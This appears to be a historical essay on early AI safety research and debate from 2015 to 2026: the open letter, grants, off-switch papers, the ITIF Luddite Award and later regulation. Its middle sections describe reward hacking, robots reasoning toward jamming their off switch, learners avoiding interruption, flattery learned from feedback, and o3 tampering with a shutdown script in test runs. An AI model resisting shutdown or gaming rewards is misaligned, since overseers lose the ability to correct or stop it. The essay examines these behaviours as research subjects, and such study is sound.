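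Two of the organisers, Russell and Tegmark, had signed an op-ed the previous spring that called AI potentially the last event in human history. Tegmark now wanted, and got, a text that people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside people who thought the press was maligning their field. The published list of signatories starts with Russell, followed by the president of the main professional association of AI researchers. It includes all three founders of DeepMind, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. The order was probably deliberate, because critics had spent the past year dismissing the warnings as the work of outsiders. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

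Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave the details in an accompanying draft paper with the same title. They called AI robust if its benefits were guaranteed, and they divided the computer science into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means being able to correct it once it is running. Their example of a validity failure came from Russell's textbook. Engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The engineers should have scored the cleanliness of the floor instead. The mistake is the same as in Bostrom's story of the sponsor and the electrodes, but this example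 used a familiar machine that nobody could dismiss as science fiction.

The paper discusses each of the four problems twice, first for systems such as driverless cars and then for machines that outperform people at most mental work. Superintelligence comes up near the end, largely in quotations from other people's reports, including one on the 2009 Asilomar meeting. The paper justifies the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, as a critic of Etzioni later did, and says it is worth a modest sum as long as the chance of success in building such machines is "non-negligible". This is a good argument about probability, but however likely a fire is, insurance is worth buying only if it would pay out. The comparison therefore assumes that the research would reduce the danger, which Ng doubted.

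### The coverage and the complaint about it

Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a report for the technology site CNET, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he placed it decades away. The BBC News headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong on two points, since the signatories had made no pledge and wanted AI research to continue. The story itself summarized the letter fairly, but ended with Hawking's remarks from December, which had nothing to do with the letter. The news agency AFP used a plain headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), and listed weapons, driverless cars and loss of control among the subjects for study.

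Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of "lying to you". The writer complained that CNET and the BBC had interviewed nobody involved in the letter and had used old quotations from Musk and Hawking instead. Popular Science interviewed Bart Selman, who had contributed to both documents, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute. Selman said the press went for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

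The complaint was right about the headlines but too hard on the reporters, whose stories were one-sided rather than made up. It also overcorrected by claiming that there was "nothing to safeguard against" until somebody showed runaway AI to be feasible in principle. This contradicted the insurance argument in the document the writer was defending. On 15 January Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. Popular Science then added an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in doing something about superintelligence.

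### What the mild wording gained and cost

Etzioni and LeCun would probably not have signed a letter about extinction. But "pitfalls" could cover anything from a mortgage program that breaches someone's privacy, which was the kind of problem that worried Selman, to the loss of human control, so each signatory could decide what he had agreed to. Selman thought the letter would calm the public, while Musk took it as support. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Etzioni, whose name was 22 places above Musk's on the letter, later told Inverse that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field".

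A signature is therefore poor evidence of what anyone thought about extinction. Researchers also had little to lose by signing a letter that recommended more research. Russell and two other early signatories, Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, later won grants from Musk's money, though he had not yet announced the gift when they signed.

Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI who had signed the open letter, saw the research as a reason for calm. In 2017 he responded to another of Musk's warnings in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He was not too worried about superintelligence because "a healthy research community" was working on it. He expected those researchers to have the safeguards ready in time, although their work had barely started.

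Still, the letter's vagueness was probably worth it. According to the institute, the breadth of the agreement persuaded Musk to give the money. A more specific letter would have had fewer of the signatories who impressed him.

### Musk's ten million dollars

Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, an American funder, added $1,186,000 because it had found more good proposals than that would cover. The largest grant was $1.5 million for a policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and the other projects averaged about $150,000 each. Tegmark said that the *Terminator* story "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". His comment seems to have had little effect on headlines. The Oxford Martin School put a news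 report on its website titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

Three of the projects aimed to have machines learn what people prefer by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Dietterich wanted a learning system to detect when it was in a situation its designers had never thought of. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had a more abstract project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. One obstacle in her field came from Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A machine building a successor that reasoned by the same rules could not, in the obvious way, prove that the successor would be reliable.

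Open Philanthropy was frank about the weak points. It wrote that the biggest risk was that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully", a risk it thought applied to the whole field at the time. Reviewers had steered applicants towards small budgets, and some strong teams from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps for that reason. Few of the projects dealt with deep learning, which was a serious gap because almost every AI system that later worried people came from deep learning. Dario Amodei, then a researcher in Ng's laboratory at Baidu, read applications for Open Philanthropy and helped to fill that gap a year later.

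### The cleaning robot

Amodei had moved to Google by June 2016, when he and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design, and saw no need to bring in extreme scenarios. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Puerto Rico letter as graduate students. The paper describes five problems and illustrates each with a robot that cleans an office.

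The first problem is side effects. If engineers reward the robot only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. They could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that should stay as it is. A general penalty for changing things is more promising, but cleaning is a change too, and a robot that minimised all change might try to stop people from moving their chairs.

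Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the intended task. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can shut off its camera or throw a cloth over the spill. That December OpenAI published a real example from a boat-racing video game. The program playing it was supposed to win races but got points for hitting targets along the way. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

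*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used "scalable oversight" to mean supervising a system when people can check only a small part of what it does. An office-cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but not a phone that somebody has dropped. If it asked about every object, it would save its owner little work, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers.

Safe exploration is a problem for any machine that learns by trial and error. The robot can try different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Behavior that is fine in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot may not detect the change.

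A student could test a version of any of these in a small simulation. That was much of the paper's appeal, and the sceptics had said such testable problems were missing. Someone persuaded by Bostrom could object that a fix that works on a simple robot may fail on a more intelligent one, and the paper does little to answer this. But it gave people with no interest in superintelligence a reason to work on problems that Bostrom's readers also cared about.

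### Why a machine might jam its own switch

Switching off an AI system that maximises a reward is harder than it sounds. Most people would switch off a robot that put a mop into a socket, and Barack Obama joked in *Wired* in October 2016 that the answer to dangerous AI was to have "somebody close to the power cord".

Suppose the robot has time to clean 100 rooms and earns one point for each. There is a one in five chance that somebody will switch it off after 50 rooms. Jamming the switch would take as long as cleaning two rooms. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 90 points (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50). If it jams the switch, it will get 98. A robot that knew all this and maximised its expected points would jam the switch, even if it had no fear of death or wish for power. It would leave the switch alone only if the chance of interruption were below 4 per cent.

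A penalty for jamming the switch deters the robot only if it is large enough for the job. With 100 rooms, a 20-point penalty is enough, because it cuts the score for jamming from 98 to 78, below the 90 the robot can expect if it behaves. With 1,000 rooms and the same one in five chance of being stopped halfway, the robot can expect 900 points if it behaves and 978 if it jams the switch and takes the penalty. The designers could instead give the robot points for being switched off, but too many would encourage it to seek interruption. If it got 60, the 100-room robot would score 110 on an interrupted day and 100 on a full one, so it would have a reason to get itself stopped, for example by waving the mop near the socket. Exactly 50 points would make it indifferent, but the designers would have to get that figure right in every situation, and an indifferent robot would still have no reason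 to protect the switch from damage.

A robot does not need to understand any of this to behave badly. If it happens to block the switch during one practice run, that run lasts longer and earns more points, and a learning program repeats whatever earned more points.

### The "big red button"

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had both signed the letter, asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how to keep a learning system from drawing that lesson. They proved that the answer depends on how the system learns.

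Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from the yard. On half its trips outside, an operator brings it back in because of rain, and it earns nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a move by what the robot did next, including anything the operator made it do. A robot using Sarsa will come to value the yard at 5 and stay indoors, so it has learned to avoid being interrupted. Q-learning, another standard method, values a move by the best action open to the robot next, whether or not the robot took it. A robot using Q-learning goes on valuing the yard at 10. By Orseau and Armstrong's definition, Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and Sarsa becomes so with a small change.

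The result is neat but limited. A safely interruptible system acts as though it will never be interrupted, so it doesn't try to stop people from using the button, but it doesn't try to keep the button working either. The proof also assumes that the button works and that somebody knows when to press it.

The researchers had taken the button for granted and studied what a machine learns from it, but the press presented them as its inventors. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* credited DeepMind with a "way of stopping robots from ruling humanity", and Newsweek wrote that the researchers had "put forward the idea of an off switch". The researchers were partly to blame, because they had used the phrase "big red button" in the paper's abstract. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) described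 the work correctly and left the button out of the title. Popular Science, which had complained about scare stories seventeen months earlier, ran *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I*, with a line underneath about "A.I. doomsayer Nick Bostrom's research institution".

### A robot that isn't sure what its owner wants

In *The Off-Switch Game*, published in November 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell took another approach. They modelled a robot that tries to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait, leaving the owner free to switch it off.

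Suppose the robot gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (6 − 4), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows whether the plan is good will allow a good one and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 points on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because, by its own estimate, waiting gives the best expected result. It treats the owner reaching for the switch as evidence that the plan is bad, whereas the cleaning robot, certain that its points measured everything worth having, treated this only as an obstacle.

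In this example, however, the robot defers only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only while *e* is below 40 per cent. The more confident the robot is, the better the owner's judgment has to be. Once the robot is 95 per cent confident in a plan, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will defer only to an owner who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

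That would be reasonable if the robot's confidence were always justified, but Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that it may not be. If programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of what people want, the robot can become confident of the wrong thing and ignore the switch when people most need it to work.

### Which lines of work lasted

The most successful line of research began with teaching machines what people prefer, the subject of a 2015 grant project led by Christiano. In 2017 he, Amodei, Legg and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like one. Nobody had to write a formula for a backflip. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model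 trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same method. People also give high marks to flattery, so models trained this way learn to flatter, a flaw of the kind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described in 2016.

| Line of work in 2015 and 2016 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning what people prefer | Standard in training language models |
| Reward hacking | Active, since models still exploit badly designed tests |
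| Scalable oversight | Active, often with one model helping people to check another |
| Explaining a system's decisions | Active, mostly as the study of what goes on inside neural networks |
| Distributional shift | Now part of ordinary machine learning |
| Safe exploration | Faded while models learned mainly from text; matters again for agents |
| Penalties for side effects | Little used for language models, though nobody refuted the idea |
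| Proofs about interruption | Little used, though keeping AI correctable remains an aim |
| Proofs about self-improving machines | MIRI largely gave this up and put policy first from 2024 |

The lines of research that prospered were mostly those that could be tested on neural networks. Much of the rest assumed that designers would write down a machine's goal or its rules of reasoning, but companies now train models whose goals nobody wrote down. Open Philanthropy had been right to notice how little of the funded research involved deep learning.

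Funders remained interested. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, opened a fund for alignment research in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support. The fund's size reflects concern more than progress. The fund's managers warn that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones.

### Was there nothing to do, and is a switch enough?

Later work answered the objection that nothing useful could be done in 2015. Within two years, people who took the danger seriously had produced a method that companies now use to make models do what users ask. Part of the groundwork was older. The Puerto Rico research paper recommended inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out people's goals from their behaviour, and cited a 2000 article on it whose first author was Andrew Ng.

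But preference learning was useful partly because it made chatbots good enough to sell, and some people who worry about extinction think it did more to speed up the AI race than to make the resulting AI safe. People still dispute whether any of the early work reduces the danger from a machine much cleverer than its makers. MIRI's research, which aimed most directly at such machines, achieved the least.

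Switching AI off has worked well so far because companies can shut down the models that run on their own computers. It fails as a general answer, since a capable system that pursues a reward can have a reason to stop people from using the switch. There is a little evidence of this in real models. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and told it to allow the computer to shut down if a shutdown began. In 7 runs out of 100, the model tampered with the shutdown program instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models complied once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. That suggests confusion about priorities more than a will to survive.

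A switch is also useless until somebody decides to press it. OpenAI could not have used one to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face without first noticing what its agents were doing. A developer also has no switch for a model that other people have downloaded. And people may not want to press a switch even when the model does nothing to resist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

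## The Luddite Award and the charge that alarm would do harm

Andrew Ng thought that worrying about AI wasted time, but the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, thought it did damage. Each year ITIF gives a Luddite Award to whoever has done the most to hold technology back. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) gave the first award, for 2014, to the American states that had blocked Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Tesla's chief executive was among the nominees a year later.

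On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) named ten nominees and opened an online vote. Two nominations concerned AI. One was for "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking as examples. The other was for advocates of a ban on "killer robots", with Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky as examples. The remaining eight included the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and the state of Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science".

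On 19 January 2016 ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won the Luddite Award with 27 per cent of the vote, in a field of ten nominees. The announcement did not give the number of votes, and people who vote on a think tank's website are not a representative sample of the public. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said he did not think Musk or Hawking were Luddites themselves. He complained that they had demonised AI, which "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research. He also found it ironic that few people invested as much in AI research as Musk.

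### Two fears under one name

Several reporters treated the two AI nominations as one. In *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, Blum wrote that Musk was among the alarmists because he had signed a July letter against killer robots. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) had a headline about Musk "comparing artificial intelligence to killer robots". In *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Bolton (2016) wrote for The Independent that the July letter warned of a superintelligence that might turn on its creators.

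The letter contains nothing of the kind. It is about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who match a description. It excludes cruise missiles, because a person chooses their targets. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would not need rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap, spread to every army and reach terrorists and dictators once one major power built them. They therefore wanted a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, reprinted the text. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next day, according to Tegmark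 (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, and 3,037 by the middle of January.

An armed quadcopter is dangerous because it does what its owner wants, while the danger of Bostrom's pi machine is that it does something nobody wanted. A person can believe in either danger without the other, and a treaty against armed quadcopters would do nothing about the pi machine. Gizmodo linked the two by suggesting that an arms race might end in superintelligent systems outside human control, but the case for a ban does not depend on that link.

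The mistake was easy to make because the Future of Life Institute had organised both this letter and the one in January, and many of the same people had signed both. Newspapers also often illustrated either subject with the Terminator, a weapon that rebels against people. InsideSources reported that Nate Soares, who had succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, complained that he could hardly appear in an article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

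Atkinson had separate reasons for opposing the ban. In passages that Gizmodo quotes, he argued that robots would spare soldiers' lives and that engineers might program them to attack only known enemy combatants, which could also spare civilians. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the bans on biological and chemical weapons had harmed neither those sciences nor American security. Their reply answers ITIF's worry that a ban would harm AI research, but not Atkinson's claim that robots would spare soldiers and civilians.

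The signatories, like ITIF, feared that the public would turn against AI. They wrote that AI weapons might cause "a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits", and Russell told GBH (2015) much the same. But Russell expected military use of AI to cause the backlash, while ITIF expected it to come from what researchers said about AI.

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 at a United Nations forum in Geneva, which works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Both Russia and Ukraine have used drones that can follow a target on their own once jamming cuts the link to the operator. A person has usually picked the target, so most of these drones don't meet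 the letter's definition, but the signatories were right that the technology was years away rather than decades. The dispute reached AI companies in February 2026, when the US Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum, partly because the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

### The debate in Washington

On 30 June 2015, six months before the award, ITIF held a panel representing both sides, with Atkinson, Russell, Soares and two roboticists, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech.

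Russell compared AI researchers to people driving towards a cliff who "kind of hope we'll run out of gas" first, according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). He repeated his warning that capable machines with slightly wrong goals might avoid being switched off. Soares said that even a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal". With about 7.3 billion people alive at the time, that chance amounts to an expected loss of about 365 million lives. He did not want anybody to stop working on AI. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes him as saying that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went each year into making machines more capable, and very little into making them serve human goals.

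Atkinson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said machines would become incredibly intelligent but would have no "intentionality" for "a very long, long time". This combined Searle's objection with Ng's. He added that frightening talk was already doing harm. In his view, AI would relieve poverty and cure diseases, so governments should double or triple research on it, but the other panellists were suggesting to policymakers and the media "that we could all die".

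The two men held similar views on research. Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should begin at once, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), and CIO reported that he accepted giving up even an important benefit if the risk is too high. He objected to publicity. But anyone who asks for money to prevent a disaster has to tell the funder what the disaster is, and a reporter will probably hear of it eventually. The January letter had avoided mentioning a disaster, but newspapers brought it up anyway when they covered the letter.

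Veloso compared AI to text messages. People who text while driving cause accidents, but rules about driving are enough to deal with this, so nobody removes texting from phones. Such rules work well for harms that people can see and correct, but the comparison does not answer Russell's argument, which was about a machine that resists correction. Arkin took neither side. He said that nobody should leave these questions to AI researchers or roboticists, since "we are an arrogant crew", and suggested that applicants for federal research grants explain the social implications of their work. His view was unusual that year, when many people were arguing that only AI researchers were entitled to an opinion.

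By December Atkinson had taken a harder line. In the report on the nominees, he wrote that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that it was premature to worry about it. He also complained that the "negative campaign" might end all funding except money for controlling AI, work he had endorsed in June.

### Name-calling and nuclear engineers

Russell and Tegmark answered on Christmas Eve. They wrote that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also warned about superhuman machines, and that if those two were Luddites along with Gates and Musk, "then the word has lost its meaning". They accused Atkinson of wanting researchers to hide risks rather than lose funding. They also argued, contrary to his prediction, that research would slow if nobody worked on control, because a visible failure would damage confidence in AI. Their example was the "Flash Crash" of May 2010,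 when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes while computers did much of the trading.

Two months later ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the label a dishonest way of "curtailing debate about problems innovation raises". It likened the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used to mock wasteful public spending from 1975 to 1988. Many of his targets were research projects, so ITIF had borrowed a method that was bad for science. The charge of name-calling is fair, since Atkinson admitted that the label did not fit the award's best-known winners. But the article likewise treated Atkinson as an outsider to science and technology, dismissing him as a man with no substantive contributions to either.

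The article also pointed out that technology companies provided most of ITIF's money. That gave ITIF an interest in keeping the public calm about AI, while Tegmark's institute, which had just distributed Musk's millions for safety research, had an interest in keeping people concerned.

In November 2016, Russell and Allan Dafoe responded to Oren Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI. They wrote in MIT Technology Review that this was like accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. The comparison also applies to ITIF, and its logic is sound, because a person can want a power station and also want it not to melt down. The history of nuclear power is less helpful to them, because public fear did hold it back in several countries, and Atkinson could have said that he wanted AI to avoid exactly this. But much of that fear followed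 the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so engineers who had prevented those accidents would have helped the industry, even if they had sounded pessimistic.

### Four predictions

Yoshua Bengio had listed some of the harms before ITIF did. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science, he said that people in his field worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening", which he thought might turn away investors and students. He also thought that some people believed the claims of extreme danger and "might take people like us as targets". His concerns and ITIF's complaints together make four predictions, each of which could have turned out wrong in a different way.

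| Predicted harm | Who predicted it | How it would come about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hysteria | Atkinson | Famous people and an eager press frighten the public | Mostly hopeful coverage and steady opinion |
| Lost funding, or a new "AI winter" | Atkinson, Bengio | Governments, investors and students turn away | Growing investment |
| Hasty regulation | Atkinson | Frightened policymakers slow AI down | Few laws, or laws with little effect on progress |
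| Attacks on researchers | Bengio | Somebody who believes the warnings turns violent | Years without an attack |

### Was there hysteria?

The best measurement from the period is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid readers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes and fears in it.

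Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, five years before Hawking and Musk spoke up. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s, and "doomsday" became one of the newspaper's characteristic keywords for AI articles after 2010. Still, the readers found only 231 mentions of that fear in the whole collection, even though a mention counted if just one of three readers marked it. Horvitz had said publicly that he saw no great risk, so he may have welcomed the optimistic result, but he also published the finding that fear of losing control had grown.

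A single newspaper does not represent the whole press. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, used Google software to score news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. They used the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief among AI researchers that journalists' use of the film was to blame for public concern, and argued that this belief discouraged researchers from talking to the public at all. Their method is weaker than the earlier one because such software scores the emotional tone of the words, which, as Fast and Horvitz had noted, is different from optimism about the future. For example, an article that calmly explained how AI might kill everybody could be scored as neutral.

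Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 70,000 headlines and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, blaming alarmist language in the news for some of the public's fear. Both results could be right, since headlines are often more frightening than the articles beneath them, as with Hawking's 2014 op-ed. But headlines alone cannot show what readers came to believe.

Newspapers are also negative about many other things. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to rate articles published between 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in four regions. It estimated that 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 per cent of articles in the same publications that were mainly about something else. In China, India and the Middle East, the figure for AI was below 15 per cent. North American articles were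 also more likely to teach a lesson of caution, by 15 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the paper allowed for the generally darker tone, leaving a little extra caution about AI.

The public has become more worried about AI. In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 55 per cent in January 2023. The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025.

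The large jump in Pew's figures came after the release of ChatGPT, when many people first used a capable AI system. But Hinton and others were also giving new warnings by then, and the polls can't show how much each contributed. Atkinson was right that framing matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2021 American study in which people who read about AI as technological progress were more willing to support related policies than people who read about its risks.

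Coverage of AI was mostly hopeful, which answers ITIF's claim that the alarmists had "stirred fear and hysteria in 2015". Hysteria is also the wrong word for a public that worries about AI and uses it anyway. People still dispute whether the press makes the public more afraid than the evidence warrants.

### The money

Atkinson's prediction about funding was wrong. Russell and Tegmark had pointed out at the time that AI was attracting more investment than ever, and that Musk had just helped pledge a billion dollars to a new laboratory, OpenAI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024, more than thirteen times as much as in 2014. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Governments also continued to support AI research. In February 2020 the White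 House proposed to double civilian spending on it within two years, the smaller of the two increases Atkinson had asked for on the panel.

Nor were students put off. The largest annual conference on machine learning had fewer than 4,000 participants in 2015 and about 13,000 in 2019.

In 2015, history should have cast doubt on the prediction that alarm would bring on an AI winter, a period in which funders lose interest and researchers lose their grants. The worry that AI was making too little progress was most common in the *New York Times* in 1988, at the start of such a winter, which the newspaper blamed on the industry's failure to live up to its promises. Funders had left because AI did too little, whereas people who warn of superintelligence say it may do a great deal, which could easily encourage investors.

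Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, and no figures could rule that out. But ITIF had written that funding might "dry up", and that did not happen.

### The laws

In June 2016, ITIF (2016) warned of "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard" AI's progress. Atkinson now counted mass unemployment and biased algorithms, along with extermination, among the myths about AI, and wrote that AI systems were no different from shovels or tractors.

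For several years policymakers did very little. The most ambitious law since then, the European Union's AI Act, took more than three years from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, so it was hardly hasty. Most of it concerns uses such as face recognition and software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added a requirement that developers of the most powerful general models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the other rules. The clearest case of haste was in Italy, where the data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in spring 2023, citing privacy and the protection of children.

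American rules have been lighter and less stable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required precautions against catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. ITIF's *News Clips* lists coverage of the think tank's argument that this law harms the national effort.

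Some of these measures did come from the fear that ITIF wanted to prevent, so Atkinson was right that the warnings would reach lawmakers. But he has so far been wrong about what would follow, because none of these laws kept the leading companies from training much more capable models every year. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong rules for AI development, but legislators had not passed anything close to such rules.

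Russell now thinks competition influences AI companies more than fear does. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he told an Indian summit that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be what prompts governments to act. Laws passed after such a disaster would probably be hasty, but governments would be reacting to the accident rather than to the warnings.

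The record so far therefore doesn't support the prediction that alarm would lead to hasty laws and slow AI down, though the prediction could still come true. ITIF and others still disagree about whether the existing laws do more harm than good.

### The attacks

Bengio had some grounds for his fear. In 1993 a bomb sent by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", badly injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a technical university near Mexico City, and a group opposed to nanotechnology claimed responsibility.

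For about ten years after Bengio's remark, nobody who feared that AI would destroy humanity seems to have carried out a comparable attack. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat it believed came from a man with past ties to Stop AI, a protest group that professes non-violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and federal prosecutors said he had been carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity.

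If the prosecutors are right about the motive, Bengio's prediction was correct, although the target was an executive rather than a researcher and such attacks remain very rare. He had said only that believers "might" attack, which is a weak claim. The attack is a harm caused by the warnings, and it gives people who issue them reason to choose their words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Bengio has himself been giving such warnings since 2023, so he presumably thinks that silence would do more harm.

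## The founding of OpenAI and the dispute over who should build advanced AI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, ten days before ITIF nominated Musk as an alarmist. The new laboratory would build the technology Musk had warned about. Altman ran Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in start-ups. OpenAI described itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its donors, who included Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion. The research director, Ilya Sutskever, had belonged to Hinton's Toronto team in 2012, and Yoshua Bengio was an adviser.

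### A reason to build

In the announcement, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, accepted many of the warnings about AI. They thought AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, though they could not say when, and they found it hard to imagine how much damage it might do "if built or used incorrectly". They concluded that at least one leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone before its own interests.

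In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that month, Musk also argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", since no small group would then have an advantage over everybody else. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* later quoted the remark as one of OpenAI's motives. Altman, interviewed alongside Musk, told Levy that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

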